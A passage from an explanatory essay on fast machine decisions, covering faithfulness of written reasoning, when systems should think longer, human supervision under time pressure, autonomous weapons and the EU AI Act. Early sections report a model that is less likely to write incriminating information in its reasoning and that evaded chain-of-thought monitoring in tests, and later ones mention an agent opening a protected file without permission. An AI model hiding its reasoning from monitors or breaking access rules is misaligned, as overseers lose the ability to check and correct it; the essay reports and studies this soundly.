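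But it matters a great deal if the reasoning omits the fact a reviewer is looking for. Suppose a bank's model blocks a payment, and its reasoning mentions the unusual amount but not the customer's foreign surname. If the model would have allowed the payment under a different surname, every sentence of the reasoning could be true and still lead the bank to look for the fault in the wrong place. The bank would find the fault by running the case again with the surname changed.

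Written reasoning is probably most informative when a model needs it to reach its answer. *MoReBench* (2025), a test of moral reasoning, accepts that the faithfulness of written reasoning is disputed but treats it as useful evidence. It argues that a model has to keep track of several considerations to weigh them, so it may need to write them down. That seems right for a long, unfamiliar case involving many people, but less convincing for a short dilemma on which the model gives the same verdict without writing out any reasoning first.

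### Shorter and unwritten reasoning

Long reasoning takes time to read as well as to write. Qwen's average passage of 2,639 tokens would be about 2,000 English words, which most people take around eight minutes to read. For decisions made in seconds, written reasoning therefore provides transparency only after the decision, unless another program reads it as it is written.

Developers can save time by training a model to reason more briefly, but this seems to make its reasoning less transparent. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) cites a July 2026 paper by Bryce Little reporting that penalising length makes written reasoning harder to monitor. The model may be keeping the steps it needs for the answer and dropping those that would mainly help a reader.

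Models can also compute for longer without writing more text. A *looped* model does this by passing its internal state through the same network layers several times before it produces a token. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's use of this design in GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model released in September 2026, alarmed several AI safety experts. They feared that other companies would copy the design and take it further, until no human could follow a model's reasoning at all, though they did not claim that it had necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor.

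Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the company's *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI found that Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes a fuller OpenAI document, which calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial" and reports it at most output lengths. Shorter reasoning alone therefore doesn't seem to explain the decrease.

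OpenAI adds that its findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that it has seen no evidence of Astra hiding reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. It also reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. If both findings are correct, the newer model behaves better but is harder to check, and evidence of its better behavior has to come mostly from its actions. This risk was foreseeable, since Gizmodo notes that OpenAI researchers had co-written a 2025 paper calling written reasoning a valuable but "fragile" way to oversee AI systems.

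OpenAI concludes that developers need auditing methods that don't rely on reading a model's reasoning. The changed-input tests are one such method, since the bank could swap the surname and compare the two decisions even if its model wrote no reasoning.

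## Choosing when to think longer

A bank that uses a model to review suspicious payments would do better to save long reasoning for cases where it might change the decision, since most payments don't need it. The software then needs a quick way to pick those cases.

### When more thought is worth the delay

Under the standard principle, published by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald in 1991, a machine should keep computing as long as the expected improvement in its decision outweighs the loss from delay.

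Suppose letting a fraudulent payment through costs £500 and blocking a genuine one costs £100. A further check always gives the right answer, but the wait costs the customer £1.

| Chance of fraud | Expected cost of allowing | Expected cost of blocking | Choice without the check | Expected saving from the check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | £0.50 | £99.90 | Allow | £0.50 |
| 20% | £100 | £80 | Block | £80 |
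| 99.9% | £499.50 | £0.10 | Block | £0.10 |

The check is worth running only on the second payment, because on the others it would almost certainly confirm what the bank was going to do anyway. The calculation also contains a moral judgment, because somebody had to decide how many pounds a blocked customer's trouble is worth.

Thinking longer is also pointless when the options are equally good. The robot that wavered over which of two other robots to save from a hole had little to gain by comparing them again, and it saved neither.

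When a decision has a deadline, the harm from delay can increase suddenly. After 0.79 s, the car in the earlier example can no longer avoid hitting the pedestrian. A machine facing a deadline needs to estimate how likely it is to finish in time and how much further computation would improve its answer.

*Anytime algorithms* reduce this risk. They have a usable answer whenever somebody stops them, and the answer tends to improve with time. The flood system with 30 possible interventions needs 1.07 s to evaluate every combination. If it tries them in random order and remembers the best so far, it has tried a million after a thousandth of a second, and the chance that at least one ranks in the top 0.001% is 99.995%. The best combination found by then could still be much worse than the best overall if only a handful keep the ambulances moving. A language model that reasons before it answers is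 not an anytime algorithm, because stopping it halfway through its reasoning leaves no answer.

### Gathering more facts

A machine can also use the extra time to collect more facts, but Lundgren (2021) argues in *Ethical machine decisions and the input-selection problem* that doing so needs its own moral justification.

Lundgren's main example comes from the debate about whom a driverless car should hit if it can't avoid a crash. If the right choice depends on whether one of the people is a grandmother, the car could guess from her appearance, but some grandmothers are young and many old women have no grandchildren. Or it could use facial recognition and a database, which would make every car part of a mass surveillance system. The people it scanned would get none of the car's benefits and could not opt out. He adds that more inputs usually make a model larger and harder to understand, so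 they can reduce transparency as well as privacy.

Extra inputs also take time to process. A machine that considers more facts might make better decisions than a simpler one when it has enough time, but worse ones under a deadline. Designers can't just remove the slow input, because it may be essential in another situation. They have to decide how much uncertainty is acceptable, which Lundgren considers a moral question as well as an engineering one.

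Lundgren mentions the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an automated test car killed a pedestrian. Investigators named the distracted human operator as the probable cause. But the software had also kept changing its classification of the pedestrian, from vehicle to "other" to bicycle, and did not identify her as being in the car's path until 1.5 s before the crash. Lundgren argues that a car's proper speed depends partly on how reliably it can identify what is around it.

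Sometimes a machine can act provisionally while it finds out more. Suppose the car needs a second to establish that the shape between the vans is a person. If it does nothing until then, it needs 28 m to stop and hits the pedestrian at 23 km/h. If it starts braking gently after 0.5 s, at 3 m/s², and brakes fully at 1 s, it stops in 24.8 m, just short of her. The gentle braking does little harm if the shape turns out to be a dustbin, and it warns the motorcyclist behind.

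### A quick solver, a slow solver and a controller

Francesca Rossi of IBM and her colleagues have turned the stopping principle into a general design called SOFAI, for "slow and fast AI". They took the idea from dual-process psychology. Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues (2021), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI*, describe how it handles a problem:

1. A quick solver proposes an answer based on past experience and gives its confidence in it.
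2. A controller makes a rough check. It accepts the answer if the confidence is high enough or there is no time for anything more.
3. Otherwise, the controller estimates how much better a slow solver would do. It runs the slow solver only if the expected gain exceeds the expected cost.
4. The system stores the result, so the quick solver can learn from the slow one.

Ganapini and colleagues tested this design in a grid experiment where a program lost points for moves and for violating constraints. The controller accepted the quick solver's move at once if the system had moved from that square more than 200 times, the current route was earning more than 80% of the usual reward, and the quick solver's confidence was above 0.4. Otherwise it normally called the slow solver if there was time and the expected reward was higher. In the reported settings, any expected improvement was enough, so the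 controller hardly weighed the gain against the time the slow solver would take.

Over 1,000 routes on each of ten grids, the combined system earned more reward than either solver alone, and in less time. At first it relied mostly on the slow solver, but after about 450 routes the quick solver was choosing more of the moves. This is a good result, but on a grid of 81 squares the program keeps returning to the same places, while a car will rarely meet the same street scene 200 times.

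In *Dual Process Motion Planning*, Yan, Fabiano and Abate (2026) used the same design to steer a simulated robot around obstacles. A neural network quickly proposes a path, and the software checks whether the path reaches the goal without a collision. If it doesn't, a slow planner runs. They tried two slow planners, one that optimises several steps ahead and one that only corrects the next movement and needs much less computation.

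| System | Success | Mean time | 90th percentile of time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optimising planner alone | 84.8% | 5.7 s | 7.1 s |
| Quick network, then optimising planner | 85.1% | 5.0 s | 8.1 s |
| Cheap planner alone | 82.0% | 0.7 s | 1.4 s |
| Quick network, then cheap planner | 84.1% | 1.0 s | 2.3 s |

Adding the quick network to the optimising planner lowered the mean time but made the slowest cases slower, because the system spends time on both solvers whenever the network fails. For a machine with a deadline, those slow cases matter more than the mean. With the faster planner, the quick network took more time to run than it saved, although it raised the success rate.

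The quick network also didn't always learn from the slow planner. On courses with a series of walls, its success rate fell from 12.6% to 4.4% as it trained on the optimising planner's solutions. Yan and colleagues think those solutions depend on long-range routes, which a network with only local information can't reproduce. Similarly, a machine's careful moral reasoning may not turn into reliable habits.

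A controller can save time by choosing between a quick and a slow solver before either starts. *Interleaving Fast and Slow Decision Making* (Gulati, Soni and Rao, 2020) tested this with the video game Pac-Man, in which the player eats dots and avoids ghosts. The quick solver alone won 10% of games and the slow one 36%. A controller that used the slow solver only when a ghost was close won 44%, and its games took 1.89 s on average, compared with 2.71 s for the slow solver alone. The opposite rule, which used the quick solver near a ghost and the slow one elsewhere, won only 18%. Thinking longer was therefore most useful in danger, but delay in this game only loses the player a few points, whereas a car that delays too long loses the chance to stop.

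*Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models* (2025) applies the SOFAI design to language, using an ordinary language model as the fast solver and a reasoning model as the slow one. Driving companies are building similar pairs. In December 2025 Waymo described software that combines a fast model that reacts to sensor data with a slower vision-language model for rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle ahead. NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1, released the same year, writes a short reason for each manoeuvre as it plans the car's path, and the company reported a latency of 99 milliseconds in road tests. That is about an eighth of the 0.79 s deadline, so a car can state a reason without missing it.

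NVIDIA also trained this model to make its reasons match its paths, but a matching reason may not have influenced the path. An independent tester could check this by changing the input, such as by removing the cyclist mentioned in the reason from a recorded scene, and seeing whether the path changes.

### When to reconsider a rule

A machine that normally follows a stored rule needs some sign that the rule may not suit the case. The queue-jumping study by Awad and colleagues, which covered 25 reasons for going to the front, suggests what such signs could be. One simple exception would let people go ahead if they don't want what the others are queuing for, such as a technician who has come to mend the deli's oven. But it would make a diabetic who urgently needs sugar wait.

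Approval varied by degrees from one reason to another. If everyone had used that exception, nearly everyone would have approved of some reasons and almost no one of the others. Awad and colleagues conclude that people were not applying a simple rule. This doesn't quite follow, because people who each applied a different simple rule could produce the same percentages.

Participants also rated how the queue-jumping would affect various people. Their verdicts were most closely related to their ratings of how much worse off everybody would be if anyone in that situation could do the same. This is only a correlation, and people who disapprove of an act may rate its effects more harshly. Still, the result suggests that a machine could store a few warning signs with each rule, such as an urgent need or a request that takes hardly any time. Designers could work out in advance what would happen if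 everyone used each exception, so the machine would only have to recognise the signs.

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, offer a broader theory of when to follow a rule and when to think again. *Contractualism* is the view that people should act on terms that everyone affected would agree to under fair conditions. Working out those terms can take a long time, so they propose that a machine should choose among cheaper approximations. It could simulate a negotiation between the people affected, imagine everyone acting in the same way, use stored weights for each person's welfare, or simply follow a rule that an earlier agreement produced. In one version, the machine chooses the method m with the highest value of

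E[Δu₁ × Δu₂ × … × Δu_N − C]

where Δu₁ to Δu_N are the N people's gains from the arrangement the method would reach, compared with no agreement, C is the cost of using the method, and E means the expected value. The gains are multiplied because this favours arrangements that benefit everyone. Gains of 2 and 3 give 6, while gains of 7 and 0 give nothing.

Suppose a rule would give two people gains of 4 and 1, at no cost, and a simulated negotiation would give them 2 and 3, at a cost of 3. The rule scores 4 × 1 = 4 and the negotiation scores 2 × 3 − 3 = 3, so the machine follows the rule. If everything is measured in units half as large, the gains and the cost all double. The rule then scores 8 × 2 = 16 and the negotiation scores 4 × 6 − 6 = 18, so the machine simulates the negotiation instead, even though the situation is the same. Levine and colleagues present the formula as one possibility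 among several, but anyone who uses it would have to justify the choice of units.

They also tested the general idea on language models, with 240 cases that an AI agent might face. In one case, the agent must decide whether to open a protected file without permission when its owner, a research collaborator, can't be reached. In the easy half, following the rule and simulating a negotiation led to the same answer. In the hard half, everyone would benefit if the agent broke the rule.

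| Instruction to the model | Text written | Accuracy on hard cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apply the relevant rule | Little | Low |
| Simulate a negotiation | Most | Nearly perfect |
| Choose between the two, by the stakes and how unusual the case is | In between | In between |

All the methods did well on the easy cases. The near-perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because Levine and colleagues based the correct answers on what people would agree to, and the negotiation prompt had the models work that out. Still, the experiment shows that models can often identify cases that need the longer method. Reblitz-Richardson had found earlier that models became more likely to follow a harmful rule when they reasoned first. This experiment complicates that finding, because what a model reasons about may matter as much as how long it reasons.

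### When the best answers arrive late

Levine and colleagues penalised longer reasoning but set no deadline. *Late but Valuable* (Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez, 2026) sets deadlines. Its tasks are simulated laboratory decisions, such as whether to accept or reject a sample of optical fibre. They have no moral content, but unlike moral dilemmas, each has a known best answer. Accepting a good sample earns 1 point, accepting a bad one loses 1, and rejecting earns about 0. If the model's answer is late, the system rejects the sample by default.

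The first comparison ignored the time spent thinking. It measured *regret*, the expected value a decision loses compared with the best one. Over 1,200 decisions, Claude Haiku 5.5 had an average regret of 0.268 when it answered at once and 0.057 when it could think first. Much of the improvement came from avoiding a single mistake. When the model answered at once, it often asked for more measurements even though there was no time left to make any. It usually noticed this when it could think first.

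Barazandeh and colleagues then looked at deadlines, using new decisions in which the only options were to accept or reject. With 60 s to answer, thinking earned 0.123 more per decision than answering at once. With 2.1 s, it earned only 0.005 more.

The best answers were also the most likely to be late, which reduced the benefit of thinking more than lateness alone would have. In another 1,200 decisions, 45% of thinking answers arrived within 2.1 s. These were worth about 0.05 more than the fallback of rejecting the sample, while the late ones would have been worth about 0.25 more. Almost all the answers that arrived in time (96%) involved no written reasoning. The model seems to have reasoned longest where its answer would improve most on the fallback, although the data can't separate the effect of the reasoning from that of the case itself.

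A designer who looks at average quality and average punctuality separately will miss this. Barazandeh and colleagues give an example in which a model's answers are worth 0.2 more than the fallback on average, and half of them arrive on time. Multiplying the two gives an expected gain of 0.1. But suppose the punctual answers are worth 0.05 and the late ones 0.35, which still average 0.2. The system can use only the punctual half, so it gains 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, a quarter of the prediction. In general the overestimate is

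t(1 − t)(v_late − v_on)

where t is the share of answers that arrive on time and the v terms are the average values of late and punctual answers. Here it comes to 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.075.

In the main experiment, this calculation predicted about twice the value that thinking delivered at the 2.1 s deadline. A repeat with 300 new decisions confirmed the overestimate but not the finding that answering at once was better than thinking at that deadline, so that finding is less certain. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, showed no clear benefit from thinking and no clear effect of the deadline, perhaps because its quick answers were already good.

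Latency also depends on how many others are using the same computer. When Barazandeh and colleagues raised the number of simultaneous requests to a small model from 8 to 56, the share of answers produced with thinking that met a 45 s deadline fell from 79.2% to 1.4%. This could be a serious problem in a flood, when many services would request answers at once.

### The fallback decides the hard cases

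At 2.1 s, the fallback made more than half of thinking mode's decisions. It also tended to decide the cases where the model could contribute most. Anyone judging such a system morally therefore has to look at the fallback as closely as at the model.

Suppose a bank blocks any payment that its model has not cleared within five seconds, and the model takes longest on unusual payments. A customer who sends money abroad to a sick relative is then more likely than most to have her payment blocked, even if the model would have allowed it a second later. The bank might truthfully report that its model treats such customers fairly, because the unfairness comes from the time limit and the rule that blocks late payments. If the bank allowed late payments instead, fraudsters could try to make their payments complicated enough to exceed the time limit.

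A fallback that suits most cases can be wrong for those in which the software runs late, so designers should test it on those cases. For the car, braking in a straight line is sensible on an empty road, but it is less obviously right if the software is slow because it is trying to account for a motorcyclist close behind.

Whether thinking is worthwhile also depends on the fallback for late answers. Barazandeh and colleagues rescored the same answers as if the system accepted samples when an answer was late. Late answers then hurt the score far more, and at deadlines of 4 and 6 s the separate averages understated the advantage of thinking instead of overstating it.

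A system can make the fallback less crude by requesting a quick answer and a considered one at the same time. It uses the considered answer if that arrives in time, otherwise the quick one, and the preset action only if both fail. When Barazandeh and colleagues applied this rule to recorded answers, it earned slightly more (0.0077 per decision) than whichever single mode was better at each deadline, but cost 1.78 times as much as requesting only the considered answer. A live test was inconclusive. The system still needs a preset action in case the network fails.

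### Deciding how to decide

The controller creates a regress. Deciding whether to think longer takes thought, so the machine might first have to decide whether that decision deserves careful thought, and so on, with each step taking time. According to Gulati and colleagues, making this choice optimally is generally intractable, so real systems approximate it.

Designers can end the regress with a fixed rule, worked out in advance, that takes almost no time to apply. In the Pac-Man program, the rule used the distance to the nearest ghost. In SOFAI, the rule is the rough check, which also makes sure enough time is left for the careful one.

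A fixed rule is also easy to inspect. A regulator could ask why the confidence threshold is 0.4 and not 0.6, and the controller could log which condition sent a case to the slow solver. The models in the laboratory study are harder to inspect. In thinking mode, Claude Haiku 5.5 determined how much to reason about each sample, and it often wrote no reasoning at all. A reviewer asking why it had answered a case immediately would have no threshold to check. A company could add a readable controller that decides when the model reasons, although the model might be better at judging which cases are hard.

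But even a readable controller depends on input from the rest of the system. If the camera software gives the pedestrian with the cardboard box a 0.3 chance of being a person, the controller can treat the classification as uncertain and slow the car while the software checks again. If the software gives her a 0.01 chance, the controller has no basis for slowing down.

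## Human supervision of decisions made in seconds

People can catch some of a machine's mistakes because they tend to make different ones. Someone looking through the windscreen, for example, could recognise the pedestrian with the cardboard box even if the software puts the probability that she is a person at only 0.01. But supervision takes time, and how much depends on what the supervisor has to do.

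### Approving, watching and setting limits

A person can approve each decision before it takes effect, watch the machine and stop it if something looks wrong, or set limits beforehand and let the machine act within them. These roughly match what military writers call a human in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) notes that these are not agreed legal categories, and that how much control an operator really has depends partly on whether they can intervene in time.

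In each arrangement somebody has to notice a problem, understand it, decide what to do and act.

| | Approving | Watching | Setting limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notice | An alert arrives with each proposal | The person has to spot the problem | Designers have to foresee the kind of case |
| Understand and decide | Before the deadline | Before the deadline | Over days or months |
| Act | Press "approve" or "reject" | Stop or override the machine | Change the software or where it operates |
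| If the person is late | The machine does not act | The machine acts | The machine acts within the old limits |

Suppose a bank holds each suspicious payment for 30 seconds while an employee reviews it. If she takes 2 seconds to notice the alert, 20 to read the details, 3 to decide and 1 to click, she finishes with 4 seconds to spare.

A supervisor who watches the machine can have much less time to step in, because she often can't tell that it has failed until it should already have acted. The car in the earlier example has to start braking within 0.79 s to miss the pedestrian, and normally starts after 0.5 s. A driver who waits to see whether it brakes has 0.29 s left to brake herself. If she then needs a second to react, the brakes take hold at 1.5 s and the car hits the pedestrian at 43 km/h. She could brake as soon as she sees the pedestrian, but she would then be driving the car rather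 than supervising it.

Watching a machine that rarely fails is also dull, and the distracted operator in the Tempe crash had this job. Suryana (2026), in *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, claims that operators keep feeling responsible only if they continuously see the situation as potentially hazardous. If that is right, a company would have to keep its operators slightly worried, which would remove much of the comfort of automated driving.

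### When approval becomes a formality

A reviewer may have time for one decision but not for the whole queue. If r decisions arrive each hour, each needs s seconds of review and m people are on duty, they can keep up only if

r·s ≤ 3,600·m

Suppose the bank's software holds 2,400 payments an hour and ten employees review them. At 26 s each, they can review 1,385 payments. To review all 2,400, they would have to spend 15 s on each, but reading the details alone takes 20 s, so they would have to approve or reject some payments without having read the details. The bank would need 18 employees to give every payment 26 s, and more if the payments arrive in bursts.

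The same calculation applies to military targets. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, US Central Command claimed that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their 2026 operation against Iran, a pace that AI-assisted systems helped them reach. One person approving every target around the clock would have had at most 86 seconds per target, while ten people sharing the work would have had up to 14 minutes per target. The claim therefore doesn't show that approval was a formality. Judging that requires knowing how many people approved targets and how much of the checking they did beforehand.

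A high approval rate also doesn't show whether employees are checking the machine's proposals. If the machine is right 99% of the time, a careful reviewer will approve about 99% of its proposals, and so will someone who approves nearly everything without looking. The bank could tell the two apart by adding known errors to the queue and counting how many each employee catches.

### Advice under time pressure

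*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) measures how often hurried people accept a machine's errors. Participants played doctors treating aliens. For each patient, they read the symptoms and a set of rules, then chose one of several medicines. The best medicine earned 1 point, a poorer but acceptable one earned 0.5, and a wrong one earned nothing.

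Some participants got advice from an AI system, with a short explanation naming an intermediate symptom that led to its choice. The experimenters set it to recommend the best medicine 60% of the time, the poorer one 20% and a wrong one 20%, so its average score was 0.70. In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. About half saw a timer that suggested finishing each patient within 60 seconds, though they could take longer.

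| Help from the AI system | Score without → with timer | Seconds per patient | Gave the same answer as poor advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.66 → 0.51 | 86 → 44 | – |
| Advice shown at the start | 0.77 → 0.74 | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| Advice shown after the person's own first answer | 0.79 → 0.76 | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |
| A random mix of these | 0.73 → 0.73 | 76 → 54 | 50% → 44% |

"Poor advice" here means any recommendation other than the best medicine. When participants received advice at the start, the timer nearly halved the time per patient and barely changed the score. With the timer, however, they also followed more poor advice, which is a problem if people are supposed to catch the machine's mistakes. Of every 100 recommendations, 40 were poor, and participants followed about 16 of these without the timer and 24 with it. The score presumably changed little because they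 also accepted good advice more often. Some of the agreement with poor advice may be coincidence, since a person working alone might also have chosen the poorer medicine.

When people were asked to answer before seeing the advice, they took 14 s longer under time pressure but agreed with poor advice less often (44% against 59%). A bank might try the same with its reviewers if it can spare the 14 s.

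Participants who followed poor advice more than most in the first ten minutes tended to do so in the next ten. They did not score clearly better than the AI system alone, whereas the other participants did. An employer could therefore test people before giving them a supervisory job, although Swaroop and colleagues found no personality trait that reliably predicted who would defer too much.

An earlier experiment with 159 people had less clear results. Participants alternated between five-minute shifts with and without the timer. The timer did not significantly increase their agreement with poor advice, but people who had worked with it kept up much the same pace after it was gone. Reviewers might likewise keep working quickly after a busy period ends.

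Time pressure can make people defer to machines. But in work by Cao and others, cited by Swaroop and colleagues, people who had already answered usually relied on the machine less when they had little time to revise. Both results would make sense if hurried people tend to keep whichever answer they have first, whether it is the machine's or their own.

These participants were solving puzzles with no real patients, and all the information was on the screen. Even those who were hurried took about 40 seconds per patient, so the results apply more to a bank's reviewers than to drivers.

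### Explanations when time is running out

Every recommendation in these experiments came with an explanation, so they can't show whether the explanation helped. In principle it helps if reading it improves the person's decision by more than the delay harms it. Suppose that an operator with 10 s to act chooses correctly 70% of the time without an explanation and 90% of the time if she finishes reading one. If she doesn't finish, a fallback action takes over, which is right half the time. Reading is worthwhile only if she finishes in more than half the cases:

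0.9p + 0.5(1 − p) > 0.7, so p > 0.5

where p is the share of cases in which she finishes. As with language models, the cases in which she would gain most from more thought may also be the ones where she runs out of time.

Drivers have very little time to read. Some cars drive themselves until they meet something they can't handle and then ask the driver to take over. In 2019 Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies of such requests and found that drivers took about 2.7 s on average to respond. At 14 m/s the car travels 38 m in that time and needs another 14 m to brake, so it would have to make the request at least 52 m before the pedestrian. Most people would take about 5 s to read a 20-word explanation, and the car would travel another 70 m in that time.

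Some people also take much longer than the average. When Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a driving simulator to take back control with no emergency and no time limit, they took between 1.9 and 25.7 s. Urgency speeds people up, but it can also make their reactions worse. Drivers in a study by Christian Gold and colleagues (2013) decided sooner when they had 5 s instead of 7 s before they reached an obstacle, but they generally reacted worse.

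Very short messages can still be useful. Jeamin Koo and colleagues (2015) had 64 people drive a simulated car that braked automatically for hazards. The car announced what it was doing ("The car is braking"), why ("Obstacle ahead"), both, or neither. People who heard only what the car was doing drove badly. Hearing only the reason led to better driving, and people liked it best. Hearing both messages led to the safest driving but made people feel worse.

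"Obstacle ahead" works partly because it draws the driver's attention to something she can check by looking. Participants in the alien puzzles could likewise quickly check the symptom named in each explanation. An explanation need not be faithful to help in this way, because a driver who looks up and sees a pedestrian benefits regardless of why the software braked.

A car can sometimes explain a manoeuvre before making it. In a simulator study of 32 people by Na Du and colleagues (2019), explanations given beforehand were associated with more trust than those given afterwards, with no difference in mental workload. Explaining first suits a planned lane change, but in an emergency the car may detect the danger only a fraction of a second before the driver does. *Explainability in Automated Driving*, which is based on observations of real drives and interviews afterwards, proposes adapting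 explanations to the person's expertise and the urgency of the situation. With less than a second left, the car should probably brake without giving an explanation.

### Control without a finger on the button

If people cannot approve or stop a decision in the time available, it may seem that they have no control over it. Campaigners and diplomats have used the phrase *meaningful human control* since about 2013 for whatever it is that people should keep. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it an influential philosophical account in 2018, with two conditions:

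- *Tracking*: the system's behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings.
- *Tracing*: at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, and recognises that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

Neither condition requires anyone to intervene while the system is running. A driverless car could meet both if it slows near schools, brakes for people, and comes from a company where some engineer or manager understands its limits and accepts responsibility. The bank employee who has 15 seconds for a decision that takes her 26 may meet neither, even though she clicks "approve" every time.

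This improves on counting button presses, but tracking is hard to measure. When the camera software misses the pedestrian with the box, the car fails to respond to a fact that its designers would care about. Every real car will miss some such facts, so tracking has to come in degrees, and somebody has to decide how much is enough. Suryana says that designers also need to identify the relevant people and quantify their reasons, and that every component, from perception to control, has to track those reasons. The reasons of a passenger in a hurry can also conflict with those of a cyclist in front of the car, and the tracking condition doesn't settle whose count for more.

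Tracing is weak in a different way, because a company could satisfy it on paper by naming a manager who has attended a training course. The condition is useful only if that manager understands the system and has the power to change or withdraw it.

### Weapons

Lethal autonomous weapons select and attack targets without human intervention. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (Anews, 2026) explains that the person who activates such a weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. Weapons are the hardest case for human supervision because a mistaken decision kills people and a late one may too.

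Two accidents in the 2003 Iraq war involved Patriot, an American air-defence system. On 23 March, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado and killed both men aboard. The software had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. A British board of inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. On 2 April, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), the software was tracking a missile that didn't exist. A commander ordered the launchers made ready, and the battery fired at once because it was in automatic mode.

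People approved the first shot but not the second. The crew that fired on the Tornado had a minute to decide, much longer than the braking car had, but they had little information besides the software's own classification.

They also had a poor idea of how likely an alarm was to be false. The US Defense Science Board counted nine engagements with enemy ballistic missiles in that campaign and about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. Suppose the software detected all nine missiles and mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. It would raise about four false alarms, so nearly a third of its alarms would be false. An operator who knew only that the software was "99.99% accurate" would be too ready to fire.

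The usual argument for letting such weapons fire by themselves is speed. A missile that travels at 600 m/s and comes into view 24 km from a ship would hit it in 40 s. If the last chance to intercept the missile is 10 s before impact and the software needs 4 s to identify it, the crew have 26 s to decide. A person who takes 12 s to check and approve each shot can deal with two missiles in that time, but eight arriving together would take her 96 s. She could approve all eight at once, but she would then be setting a limit for the weapon, such as "fire at anything that approaches this fast from this direction for the next minute".

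That is a strong argument for automatic defence against missiles, particularly in an area cleared of civilian aircraft. Armed forces have begun to apply it more widely. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports on American targeting guidance from April 2026 that describes future systems in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor. According to the guidance, the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, which may be true of present systems.

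However, people often choose the pace, and Susser's point about deadlines that organisations set for themselves applies here. A ship's captain cannot slow an incoming missile, but commanders attacking a building can usually wait for another check because the building will not move. The 1,000 targets in 24 hours probably included some that could move or shoot back, and many that could not.

Even when a country has chosen to act quickly, it can be difficult to slow down alone, because each side has to respond in time to the other. A country that insists on slow approval may fear losing to one that doesn't. This seems to me the best reason for international rules, which could slow both sides at once. Setting limits in advance also doesn't guarantee restraint. According to Outlook India, a New York Times investigation found that Russian operators directed a drone towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia,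 Ukraine, in July 2026, and that its software then picked the target, apparently some propane tanks. Three civilians died. Homeland Security Newswire adds that investigators found no antenna for contact with an operator. If the drone had none, nobody could have stopped it.

American policy rests on the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which calls for designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that the policy doesn't require a human in the loop, contrary to what many officials say. Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that it is unclear what level is "appropriate" and who decides. The vagueness lets one policy cover both a ship's missile defences and a drone that hunts for vehicles, but also makes it hard to violate.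 The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive by early September 2026, so the wording may have changed.

Even when limits are set beforehand, someone needs to check how the weapon behaves in use. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a congressional watchdog's survey of ten officials, each working on a different military AI project. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The sample was small, out of more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage.

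Efforts to agree on international rules have moved slowly. A review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties, ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), governments gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be binding. The convention works by consensus, and The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries wanted a binding treaty but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed one.

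### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design civilian systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system in a safe state. The design must also help them remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

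Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight proportionate to a system's risks, autonomy and setting, so a person doesn't generally have to approve each decision. The requirement is stricter for software that identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. In most cases, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers accepted this delay because a false match could lead to an innocent person's arrest.

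An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed fields, such as software that ranks emergency calls, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, such as lifts.

Several of the fastest decisions fall outside Article 14. The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes. Cars come under separate vehicle-safety law, and the EU must take the Act's requirements into account when it updates that law. The list of high-risk uses in finance excludes fraud-detection software, so Article 14 probably wouldn't cover the bank's payment checks either.

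The flood system would probably be covered, because it controls roads and electricity. Its operators would then need a way to stop it safely, which takes planning. If they halt it after it has opened the sluice but before it has closed the road that will flood, they could leave drivers in the path of the water.

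## Explaining and answering for a decision afterwards

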